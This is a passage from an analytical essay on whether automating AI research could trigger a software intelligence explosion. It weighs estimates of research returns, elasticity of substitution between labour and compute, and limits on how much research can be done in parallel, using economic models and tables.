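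Chan and colleagues use newer estimates of r, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by publications in three subfields (computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models) and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, the 90 percent credible interval is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values well below 1.

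Publication counts are an imperfect measure of research effort because ideas spread between fields. For example, the Transformer uses residual connections, a technique inspired by work in computer vision that a count of language papers would exclude. A broader count would include many irrelevant papers. The error could go in either direction, depending on whether the omitted work grew faster or slower than the counted work.

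The averages for the three subfields are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ above 1 would mean that researchers working at the same time help each other more than they get in each other's way, contrary to the usual assumption. More likely, the data cannot separate λ from β, or growing compute made the researchers look more productive than they were. The speed of any acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, not on their ratio, r. With these averages, each doubling of A takes 76 percent as long as the last, and the growth rate becomes ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings. With a λ of 0.5 and the same r, that would take about 24 doublings.

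### Estimates from inside a company

Ho and Whitfill also tried a more direct measure of research effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold, while algorithmic efficiency grew threefold. To combine the two inputs, they used the share of the research budget spent on each, because in a competitive market an input's share of spending equals its elasticity. They guessed that compute took 59 to 75 percent of the budget and settled on two thirds, which leaves one third for labour. In natural logarithms, the calculation is

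r = 1.1 / (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) = 0.96

The estimate depends on which inputs researchers count in the denominator. Counting only staff would have given 1.1 / 0.85, or about 1.3, from the same data, which is within the range of the publication-based estimates. Counting both staff and experiments gives 0.96, but if experiments are then held fixed, only the labour third of that remains, or 0.32.

Ho and Whitfill apply the same reduction to all their estimates. A weight of one third on labour lowers the range from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.63, which is too low for progress to accelerate. The reduction isn't needed if the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as A rises. The disagreement about experiments can therefore change the estimates by a factor of three, more than the difference between the subfields.

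The growth rate of A is just as important and no better known. Epoch AI's best guess for all training is that A grew tenfold a year, which would make OpenAI's r 2.0. At the 1.9-fold rate that Patel and Han measured with public methods and data, r would be 0.56. OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, whose staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than its own. Counting that staff and compute would lower the growth rate of inputs and raise r. The market for AI chips is not very competitive, so compute's share of spending may misstate how much it contributes to research.

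Ho and Whitfill concluded that researchers would now learn more from experiments than from further statistics. They suggested measuring how much progress comes from better data, which Patel and Han have since done in small runs. Another proposal was to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. This would directly measure how much a shortage of chips slows research. Researchers could also test whether methods developed in small runs keep their advantage in large ones. That would be expensive, because showing that a method works at the frontier requires a frontier-sized training run, which only a few companies can afford.

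Even a good estimate of r for today's research would not apply forever. No algorithm can be infinitely efficient, so r must eventually fall below 1. Forethought sees no reason to expect this soon after AI matches human researchers. It notes that the first such systems will probably take orders of magnitude more computation to train than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that much better methods are possible.

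### When AI can do only some of the work

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as many tasks, with AI able to do a growing share and people doing the rest, instead of assuming that AI has taken over all research. He also objects to measuring research labour as a single quantity, because this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than one outstanding researcher. In his model, progress feeds back into research in two ways. More capable AI can do a larger share of the tasks, and more efficient AI produces more output per chip on the tasks it can do.

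Self-sustaining acceleration requires AI to improve in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks ever faster, but research has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own return, and the lower of the two determines whether growth accelerates. The share of tasks that only people can do has to shrink fast enough, but it never reaches zero in the model, so complete automation isn't necessary.

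Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return much as Ho and Whitfill do, by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. He measures capability by the time horizon reported by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He combines the growth of the time horizon with data on how long different tasks take people to estimate how quickly the share of tasks AI cannot do is shrinking.

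| Return | Central estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

When he drew values at random from the uncertainty in each input, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the draws. Efficiency was the lower return in 80 percent of them. The growth rate of efficiency alone accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. Progress accelerated in 85 percent of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the slowest fifth.

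An efficiency return of 1.07 is close to the 0.96 from OpenAI's data, and both are too uncertain to show whether the true value is above or below 1. Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, and he states that it doesn't cover shortages of compute for experiments or training. If experiments carry two thirds of the weight and do not come to need less compute, 49 percent is much too high. The simulations in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* include this constraint by holding experimental compute constant.

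### When chips and income respond too

Over several years the stock of chips isn't fixed, because AI can help design better chips and revenue from AI can pay for more of them. Cunningham and colleagues leave a model with several research sectors to future work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) provides one. Each sector has its own diminishing returns, but progress in one can make research in the others more productive, and higher output can finance more research everywhere. Growth accelerates if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no sector could accelerate by itself.

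In a simplified example with two sectors, software research again has an r of 1.5 and a weight of one third on labour, and better algorithms do not reduce the compute that experiments need. Each doubling of A therefore produces only half of another doubling, so progress on fixed chips slows.

The other sector is chip research, which raises B, the amount of computation a dollar buys. Forethought reports an estimate that each doubling of cumulative research spending on graphics chips between 2006 and 2022 brought about five doublings of B, though it warns that this may be too high. Suppose AI has a weight of 5 percent in chip research and people do the rest. Doubling the AI labour then adds 0.05 doublings of research effort, and so 0.25 doublings of B. A doubling of B lets a constant budget pay for twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, which brings 1.5 doublings of A.

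| Starting from | Further doublings of A | Further doublings of B |
|---|---|---|
| One doubling of A | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| One doubling of B | 1.5 | 0.25 |

If A doubles once, the software loop adds half a doubling, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two doublings. Those two bring half a doubling of B, which the chip loop raises to two thirds. That increase in B then brings exactly one new doubling of A, so the process just sustains itself. With a weight of 6 percent instead of 5, each round would bring about 1.3 new doublings of A, and growth would accelerate. Neither sector could sustain growth alone, since one doubling in either would produce at most half of another.

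Revenue can lower the threshold further. If each doubling of A also raised revenue enough to buy 7 percent more chips, the required weight of AI in chip research would be less than 4 percent.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If a doubling of research effort brought 2.5 doublings of B instead of five, AI would need a weight of 10 percent. It would also need 10 percent if useful experiments had to grow in size with training runs and the company used its extra chips for both, because the number of experiments would then stay the same. But 10 percent of chip research is still a small share compared with the complete automation that the example assumes for software.

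Davidson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a simulation where full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. They find that this still happens when there are tasks AI can't yet do, as long as automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues caution that nobody has data on which tasks will remain difficult to automate or how much they would slow research.

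A company can start using a better algorithm almost immediately, but a better chip design may need years of manufacturing and construction before it adds much computing power. Until then, only software improvements can speed up further software research, and in this example that effect is too weak to keep progress from slowing.

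## Whether more research labour can make up for scarce compute

The examples so far combine labour and experiments in a weighted product, R = E^(1−a) × L^a. Under that formula, enough extra labour can always make up for a reduction in experiments. If labour has a weight of one third, a company that loses half its experiments can restore its research effort with four times as many researchers. The formula may overstate how much labour can help, because at some point the extra researchers would have little to do but wait for results. A more general formula does not assume that labour can always make up for fewer experiments.

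### The formula and its ceilings

Economists often combine two inputs with a production function whose elasticity of substitution is constant:

R = [(1−a) × E^ρ + a × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The new parameter, ρ (rho), sets how well one input replaces the other. It is another way of writing the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma):

σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its compute per researcher by σ percent. Labour and compute are substitutes when ρ is positive (σ above 1) and complements when ρ is negative (σ below 1). At ρ = 0, σ is 1 and the formula becomes the weighted product.

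Suppose E, L and R all equal 1 today. Now hold E at 1 and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and R approaches

maximum R = (1−a)^(1/ρ)

With equal weights, a ρ of −0.4 and fixed compute, even an unlimited number of researchers, however skilled, would multiply research effort by no more than 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, gives the ceilings for equal weights. But Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put two thirds of the weight on compute, which makes the ceilings much lower:

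| ρ | σ | Maximum R, equal weights | Maximum R, two thirds on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 or more | 1 or more | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Forethought treats R as the speed of progress. If λ is instead 0.75, as in the earlier examples, ceilings of 5.7 and 32 on research effort limit progress to 3.7 and 13 times today's speed.

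Getting near the higher ceilings takes an enormous amount of labour. With equal weights, R grows like this:

| Growth in labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000-fold | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |

Forethought concludes that the difference between −0.2 and 0 matters little until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. That threshold seems too high, since the two values already give results that differ threefold when labour has grown 1,000-fold. A company with a few thousand human staff and enough chips to run millions of AI researchers might reach a 1,000-fold increase on the first day of full automation.

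### The argument from factories

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes the best-known version of the argument that compute will stop a software-driven acceleration. AI research needs both experiments and thought, and the essay expects these to be complements to some degree. It notes that AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress of any software field, each about three- to fourfold a year. Because there is no good estimate of σ for AI research, the essay uses Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly −0.4. At that value, according to the essay, any acceleration dies out before efficiency has improved tenfold.

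Forethought could not tell where the tenfold figure came from, but a short calculation gives something like it. On fixed chips, progress accelerates only while r times the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour is above 1. When labour and compute are complements, that elasticity falls as labour grows. If it starts at one half and r is 3, which is high compared with most estimates, the product starts at 1.5. With a ρ of −0.4, the elasticity falls to one third once labour has grown 5.7-fold, which brings the product down to 1 and ends the acceleration. With a ρ of −0.2, acceleration would last until labour had grown 32-fold. With an r of 2 or less, it would never begin.

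Moving chips from running AI systems that do research to running experiments gives only a one-time gain. If half the chips already run experiments, moving the rest can at most double the number of experiments, and so at most double the pace of research that those experiments can support.

The argument depends on three disputable assumptions: that factories are a good guide to AI research, that today's mix of labour and compute is a sensible starting point, and that the formula still holds when labour has grown thousands of times over.

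### Are factories a good guide?

Economic estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which with equal weights puts the ceiling between 2 and 100. Forethought expects AI research to be less constrained than these estimates imply. AI researchers can test ideas on small models, whereas a washing machine manufacturer can't learn much by making smaller washing machines. Researchers can also stop failing experiments early and make nearly every part of their software faster.

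The factory estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If that is right, better staff alone would take a company past a ceiling of 5.7. However, the survey was small, and nobody has worked at such a company.

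Estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero over longer periods. Charles Jones has suggested that this is because businesses need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Forethought says that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks. That may be possible for planning and coding, but a company also has to test whether its new way of doing research works, which uses some of its scarce chips.

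Forethought settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0 largely because it finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. This is more an intuition about the answer than evidence for it, though it draws on conversations with AI researchers about what they would do with abundant labour. Forethought acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

### Is today's mix the right baseline?

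The researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that the formula assumes labour and compute are in balance now. If the whole AI industry had its present chips but only one employee, a man of average ability who thought ten times as slowly as other people, he could set E, L and R to 1, pick a ρ of −0.4 and conclude that no number of geniuses would make progress more than about six times as fast. He would be wrong, because real companies make progress far more than six times as fast as he would.

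Past growth in compute and labour raises a related problem. On Greenblatt's rough figures, compute for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current boom, while research labour grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two had equal weights in 2012 and ρ was −0.4, compute would now be so plentiful relative to labour that 1 percent more of it would raise research effort by less than 0.03 percent. No company would then spend most of its research budget on chips, but the leading companies do.

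Davidson accepts much of this as an objection to the simple formula, but doesn't accept that the starting point is arbitrary. Companies pay very high salaries for the best researchers, and those researchers keep asking for more compute, so more of either input must still be valuable. In the world with one slow employee, the imbalance would be obvious, because nobody would pay for more chips when he couldn't use the ones he had.

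The sceptics also have a better formula, which replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments. That number is proportional to E / T and has not grown 100-million-fold. It may even have shrunk a little, because training runs grew as well. Davidson guesses that research labour has grown about tenfold in a decade, after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. If the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant, a ρ of −0.4 would have moved compute's weight from 50 to 72 percent, close to its actual share of spending. A ρ of −0.2 would give 61 percent, which fits about as well. The historical objection is therefore weak against this formula, but history does not confirm the formula either.

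Forethought replies that this version implies a slowdown that hasn't happened. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. The strength of this reply depends on how far the number of experiments has fallen. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, tenfold growth in labour would still have raised research effort by almost half if the number of experiments had halved. If the number had fallen to a tenth, the same growth in labour would have left research effort 60 percent lower, a drop that people would have noticed. Leading companies have also taken a growing share of the world's chips, so the number of experiments they can run may have fallen much less than the global number.

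A company could avoid the shortage by planning a smaller training run. If the run used 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁸, the same chips could perform 1,000 times as many experiments of nearly full size. The company would give up a 1,000-fold advantage in training compute, which would take three years to recover if efficiency grew tenfold a year and a little over six if it grew threefold. That could be worthwhile if research became many times faster.

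However, some ideas show no benefit in small models. Researchers could hardly have developed reasoning models by experimenting on systems the size of GPT-2, which could not reason well enough for the method to have any effect. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and some small-scale tests by a team at the University of Chicago. The team found that the most important past advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and that developers could not simply scale them up from smaller versions. This supports counting near-frontier experiments, at least for the most important discoveries.

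### Extrapolating a thousandfold

Most estimates of ρ come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, but full automation of AI research could change that ratio by a factor of thousands within months. Forethought calls extrapolating that far heroic and notes that economists use the formula mainly because its mathematics is convenient.

However, evidence that labour can easily replace compute today would not rule out a bottleneck later. The critique *comment on barnett 2025* considers a 1,000-fold increase in remote workers and shows that an elasticity of substitution that starts high can fall arbitrarily fast if the work is slightly more varied than the formula assumes. A company might easily replace some experiments with careful thought at first, then reach experiments that nothing can replace.

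In the opposite direction, Forethought credits Greenblatt with the observation that enough AI researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. They would need no experimental compute, so a negative ρ can't be right in the extreme. The argument is logically sound, but it doesn't help a company with a fixed number of chips, because AI researchers also run on chips and would use far more of them to do the arithmetic than the experiment itself would.

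A more practical objection is that the formula allows for only one way of doing research. Developers need just one route to better AI that requires few experiments. Chan and colleagues list better extrapolation from small runs, experiments that use less compute, a shift towards approaches that rely less on compute, and algorithmic work that requires no experiments. If any of these works well, researchers will move to it, and the overall ρ will be closer to that of the best route than to the average. But a chip shortage affects several of these routes at once, so their chances of success are not independent.

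Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Epoch AI's view is closer to this than the debate might suggest, since it calls an acceleration from software alone unlikely but admits that its evidence is poor.

### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to measure σ in AI research itself. They also work out what σ implies for acceleration on fixed chips when better algorithms don't reduce the compute that experiments need. If σ is 1, the condition for acceleration is the one already given for the weighted product. If σ is above 1, it is the easier condition for labour alone. If σ is below 1, acceleration requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Human researchers could then have set off an explosion without help from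 AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

No company reveals its production function, but its purchases say something about it. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will buy each input until the last dollar spent on either adds the same amount of research effort. For the constant-elasticity formula, this implies

ln(E / L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

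σ is the slope of the line when the log of compute per employee is plotted against the log of wages relative to the price of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a σ of 1 means that compute per employee rises tenfold and the split of the budget stays the same. Compute per employee would rise 380-fold with a σ of 2.58 and wouldn't change with a σ of zero.

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, for 2023 and 2024. They estimated the slope in two ways, each time allowing for permanent differences between companies. One version uses research compute as it stands. The other replaces it with the number of near-frontier experiments, which adds the size of training runs to the equation:

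ln(E / L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + (1 − σ) × ln T

The raw version gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes, with no ceiling on the progress extra labour could produce. The near-frontier version gives −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

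The two versions lead to opposite conclusions from the same purchases because one uses the price of an arithmetic operation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. The price of an operation fell steeply while wages did not, and companies moved their spending towards compute, as buyers do when the cheaper good can replace the more expensive one. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still moved their spending towards experiments, as buyers do when a good they can't replace becomes more expensive.

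The results hold up in most of the paper's checks:

| Version of the estimate | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

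The paper describes the last row as similar to the others, but its σ of 0.89 makes labour and compute complements rather than substitutes, unlike the other rows. One way to get this figure is to assume that better algorithms make research compute cheaper, with efficiency doubling every eight months. Compute then became cheaper even faster than its price suggests, so the shift towards it looks like a weaker response to the falling cost. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling of about 300, and a σ one standard error lower implies a ceiling of about 14.

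But the ceiling no longer applies if better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a useful experiment. If each doubling of A halves that compute, both inputs double with A, and under this formula research effort doubles too, whatever σ is. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, even if labour and compute are strong complements. In the intermediate case, where the number of useful experiments grows as A^h and h is below 1, complementarity does matter, because research effort eventually grows only as fast as the slower input. Acceleration then requires r × h to exceed 1. With an r of 1.5, each doubling of A would have to cut the compute needed for a useful experiment by 37 percent, compared with 29 percent under the weighted product with a one-third weight on labour. These thresholds are close, so how quickly the compute needed per experiment falls matters more than the exact value of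 σ.

Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data are weak. The years they list give 25 observations, but their main tables report 27. The headcounts include sales and office staff. Many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the compute prices are rental rates for the chips each company was probably using.

The largest problem is that no company publishes its research compute. Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They estimated training compute from published models. By this method, OpenAI's research compute in 2024 would have cost very roughly $30 million to rent, but the company spent about $5 billion on research and development compute that year. An error of the same proportion every year would change only the constant and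 not σ, but an error whose proportion grew or shrank over time would affect σ.

The fixed ratio of research to training compute is a bigger problem for the near-frontier version. It makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and the paper acknowledges that this could make the estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute, T, on both sides of the equation. Once T is held constant, research compute can't vary either, so the estimate of σ depends entirely on whether headcount responded to prices. A company that was already hiring as fast as it could would show little response, even if its researchers could easily have done without experiments.

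Whitfill and Wu give one statistical reason to prefer the near-frontier version. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not change the estimate of σ, but it changes completely. That is a good reason to doubt the raw version, though both versions could be wrong. The study shows that the answer depends on what counts as an experiment, but it doesn't come close to establishing a value for σ.

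### Research as many tasks

Instead of two inputs, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides research into many tasks, some of which machines do. The tasks combine through the same kind of formula with a negative ρ, so progress depends most on whatever goes slowly. His laboratory has a fixed budget and can move money between tasks. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that take up a share s of the budget, the speed of research rises by a factor of

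1 / (1−s) × (1−s)^(1/ρ)

The first part appears because the laboratory no longer pays for the tasks that machines do perfectly, and can spend the money on the rest. The second part is the ceiling from the two-input formula. With a ρ of −1 and a third of the budget going to machines, each part is 1.5, and multiplying them makes research 2.25 times as fast. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks, because the others need microscopes or particle accelerators, research becomes 1.44 times as fast.

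Taking over more tasks does far more than getting better at the same ones. Suppose that people do the tasks that take up the other two thirds of the budget, and that AI is infinitely good at everything machines do:

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed of research |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25 percent | 4 times |
| 50 percent | 9 times |
| 90 percent | 225 times |

AI would have to take over slightly more than half of human researchers' work to make research ten times as fast. Benjamin Jones concludes that millions of genius-level AIs would not transform a field where most human work must happen outside a computer.

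His evidence for a ρ near −1 comes partly from an earlier study he co-wrote, which found a negative ρ in every one of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, with a median of about −1. That study compared teams made up of different people, so it is only indirect evidence about people and machines. He also points to his own field, economics, where a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet the field has not advanced at anything like that rate.

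He does expect extreme AI to multiply progress enormously in fields such as software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work. AI research has something in common with both software design and particle physics. Its experiments are programs, which AI can write and run without a laboratory, but they still take up chips. If compute made up two thirds of the budget and all the human work became free, the formula with a ρ of −1 would again give 2.25 times as much progress. A company that couldn't buy more chips with the money it saved would get only 1.5 times as much.

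Running AI models to do research takes chips as well. Cunningham and colleagues note that if a model's capability and the inference compute to run it are strong complements, slow growth in inference compute could also hold research back. A better model would then be of limited use to a company that could run only a few copies of it.

### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers might know things that payroll data don't show. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and most of the others were academics. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in 5. Some of those who mentioned compute saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others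 thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

The figure of 11 out of 25 doesn't show how opinion was split, because the interviewers asked open questions and those who didn't mention compute may have had no view on it or been thinking of something else. The team invited 182 people, found many of the participants through personal contacts, and had one person sort the answers into themes. The interviews also took place more than a year ago, before the models of 2026.

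Researchers said in ten interviews that limited compute would force companies to choose between serving customers and speeding up their own research. One guessed that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. That suggests companies would gladly replace researchers with AI while AI labour is cheap, but it doesn't show how far they could go before they ran short of compute for experiments.

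Fifteen participants also distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. This matters for σ because a researcher who can reject a bad idea by thinking about it saves an experiment, so labour with good judgement can partly replace compute. Labour that only writes code faster produces more ideas to test and makes the compute shortage worse.

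Whitfill and Wu hope to measure the elasticity with randomised trials. If a trial assigned compute budgets at random, as Ho and Whitfill proposed, the size of the cuts would matter. With equal weights, researchers with a tenth of their usual compute would take 3.2 times as long to do the same work if ρ is 0 and 4.1 times as long if it is −0.4, a difference that a small trial could easily miss. With a hundredth of their compute, they would take 10 or 26 times as long. Their ratio of labour to compute would then match that of a company whose workforce had grown 100-fold while its stock of chips stayed fixed, which is far outside the range of the factory data.

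## Limits on how much research can be done at once

A huge AI workforce might achieve little even if a company could give each new researcher as many chips for experiments as its existing researchers have. The company would still need to find useful work for all of them to do at the same time. Jones's equation represents this difficulty with the parallel-work exponent, λ. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the speed of research, and a hundredfold speed-up requires 10,000 times as many researchers.

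That is expensive, but the equation always allows it, however large the workforce already is. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. He imagines a robot factory whose owner wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. But under Jones's equation, if 100 engineers would take two years and λ is 0.5, about a trillion engineers would take ten minutes.

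A second research team must do different work from the first to discover anything new, whereas a second factory can double output by copying the first.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer architecture, is a simple example of a true ceiling. If a fraction f of a job becomes S times as fast and the rest does not change, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f / S)

*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies this to science. If AI makes 40 percent of the work 90 times as fast, the whole job gets only about 65 percent faster. If AI did that 40 percent instantly, the gain would rise to 67 percent.

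The formula also works for adding people. Suppose a project would take one researcher 100 days. She can share out 95 days of the work, but the other five days consist of steps that each depend on the result of the one before. With n researchers, the project takes 5 + 95/n days:

| Researchers | Days | Speed-up under Amdahl's law | Speed-up if λ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
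| 100 | 5.95 | 16.8 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 5.01 | 20 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.00 | 20 | 1,000 |

Small teams do better under Amdahl's law than under the power formula, so data on small teams would not reveal the ceiling. In a team of about 19, one percent more researchers raises the speed by half a percent. A statistician who studied only teams of that size would estimate λ at 0.5 and predict that 100 times as many researchers would be ten times as fast, when under Amdahl's law they would be about twice as fast.

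Cunningham and colleagues use similar arithmetic to show how AI progress could accelerate for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half of the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute needed for that process to zero, overall efficiency would only double. They call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

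Amdahl's law treats the sequential part of the work as fixed, which is too pessimistic over long periods. If AI did the five days of sequential steps in half a day, the maximum speed-up in the example would rise from 20 to 200. That could happen if the steps are mostly thinking, but faster thinking doesn't shorten the time researchers spend waiting for a training run to finish.

### Trying many approaches at once

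Researchers can also work in parallel by testing different solutions to the same problem. Economists have studied this since the 1950s, when the RAND Corporation was advising the US Air Force on how many competing projects to pay for.

Suppose each approach takes a month and $1 million to test, and has a 10 percent chance of working, independently of the others. A company that tests n approaches at once has a probability of 1 − 0.9^n of succeeding each month. It needs 1 / (1 − 0.9^n) months on average and spends n million dollars per month.

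| Approaches tested at once | Average time in months | Average cost in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 15.4 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 22.8 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 50.3 |

Testing five approaches at once instead of one saves three quarters of the time and adds only 22 percent to the cost, because the company would probably have had to run most of those tests anyway. Going from 20 approaches to 50 more than doubles the cost but saves only about four days. The project takes at least one month however much the company spends, so parallel testing can make it at most ten times as fast.

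Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, analysed problems of this kind, with many possible approaches that each have a low chance of success. According to *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011), it is worth supporting more approaches at once when the benefits of success are larger and when each approach is less likely to work. In the example, if each month of delay costs $5 million, the cheapest plan is to test eight approaches at once. That number rises to 20 if a month of delay costs $50 million, and to about 30 if delay still costs $5 million a month but each approach has only a 1 percent chance of success.

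Companies can also save money by dropping weaker projects early. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) developed a mathematical model for running projects in parallel during the early, cheaper stages of development. This strategy seemed most useful when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance. An AI company can similarly test many ideas on small models and only the best few on large ones, provided that the small-model results also hold for large models.

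Testing 50 approaches at once is faster than testing them one by one, but it takes about five times as much compute per success. For a company with a fixed stock of chips, that leaves less compute for other problems. When each discovery depends on the one before, the discoveries must still be made in order. Ten problems like the one in the example, solved in sequence, would take at least ten months with any number of researchers.

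### A ceiling that rises with technology

In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, adds a ceiling on effective research effort to the growth model. His term "parallelization technology" covers whatever lets people or machines divide up research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on a single project. In the model, effective research effort is the smaller of raw effort, R, and the most effort that parallelization technology can absorb.

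If M is the most effort that current technology can absorb, adding this idea to Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = k × min(R, M)^λ × A^(1−β)

As long as R is below M, this is the ordinary equation. Once R exceeds M, adding researchers or chips of the same speed contributes nothing, and only better parallelization technology helps.

That technology improves too, and better AI may help to improve it. Suppose M grows in proportion to A^z, where z measures how strongly progress raises the ceiling. Suppose also that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips and that experiments are not in short supply, so R grows in proportion to A. While the ceiling holds research back, the equation becomes

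dA/dt = constant × A^(1+λz−β)

Growth accelerates if λ × z is greater than β, or equivalently if r × z is greater than 1. For an r above 1, this gives the three cases that Trammell describes:

- If z is 1 or more, the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort. Progress accelerates as in the usual model.
- If z is between 1/r and 1, the ceiling rises more slowly than research effort but faster than new ideas get harder to find. Progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
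- If z equals 1/r, the ceiling rises just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. Automation raises the growth rate once, and A then grows exponentially.

If z is below 1/r, the growth rate falls again after the initial jump.

To see how these cases play out, take the earlier values of 0.75 for λ and 0.5 for β, which make r 1.5. Before automation, A doubles once a year. Automation then multiplies raw research effort by 10,000, but the available tools can absorb only 16 times the old effort. Research becomes 8 times as fast instead of 1,000 times, so the next doubling of A takes about 1.5 months. After that, the path depends on how much each doubling of A raises the ceiling:

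| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of A | z | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for A to grow 1,024-fold | Time for A to grow about a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1 | 0.84 | 8 months | 9 months |
| 78 percent | 5/6 | 0.92 | 10 months | 15 months |
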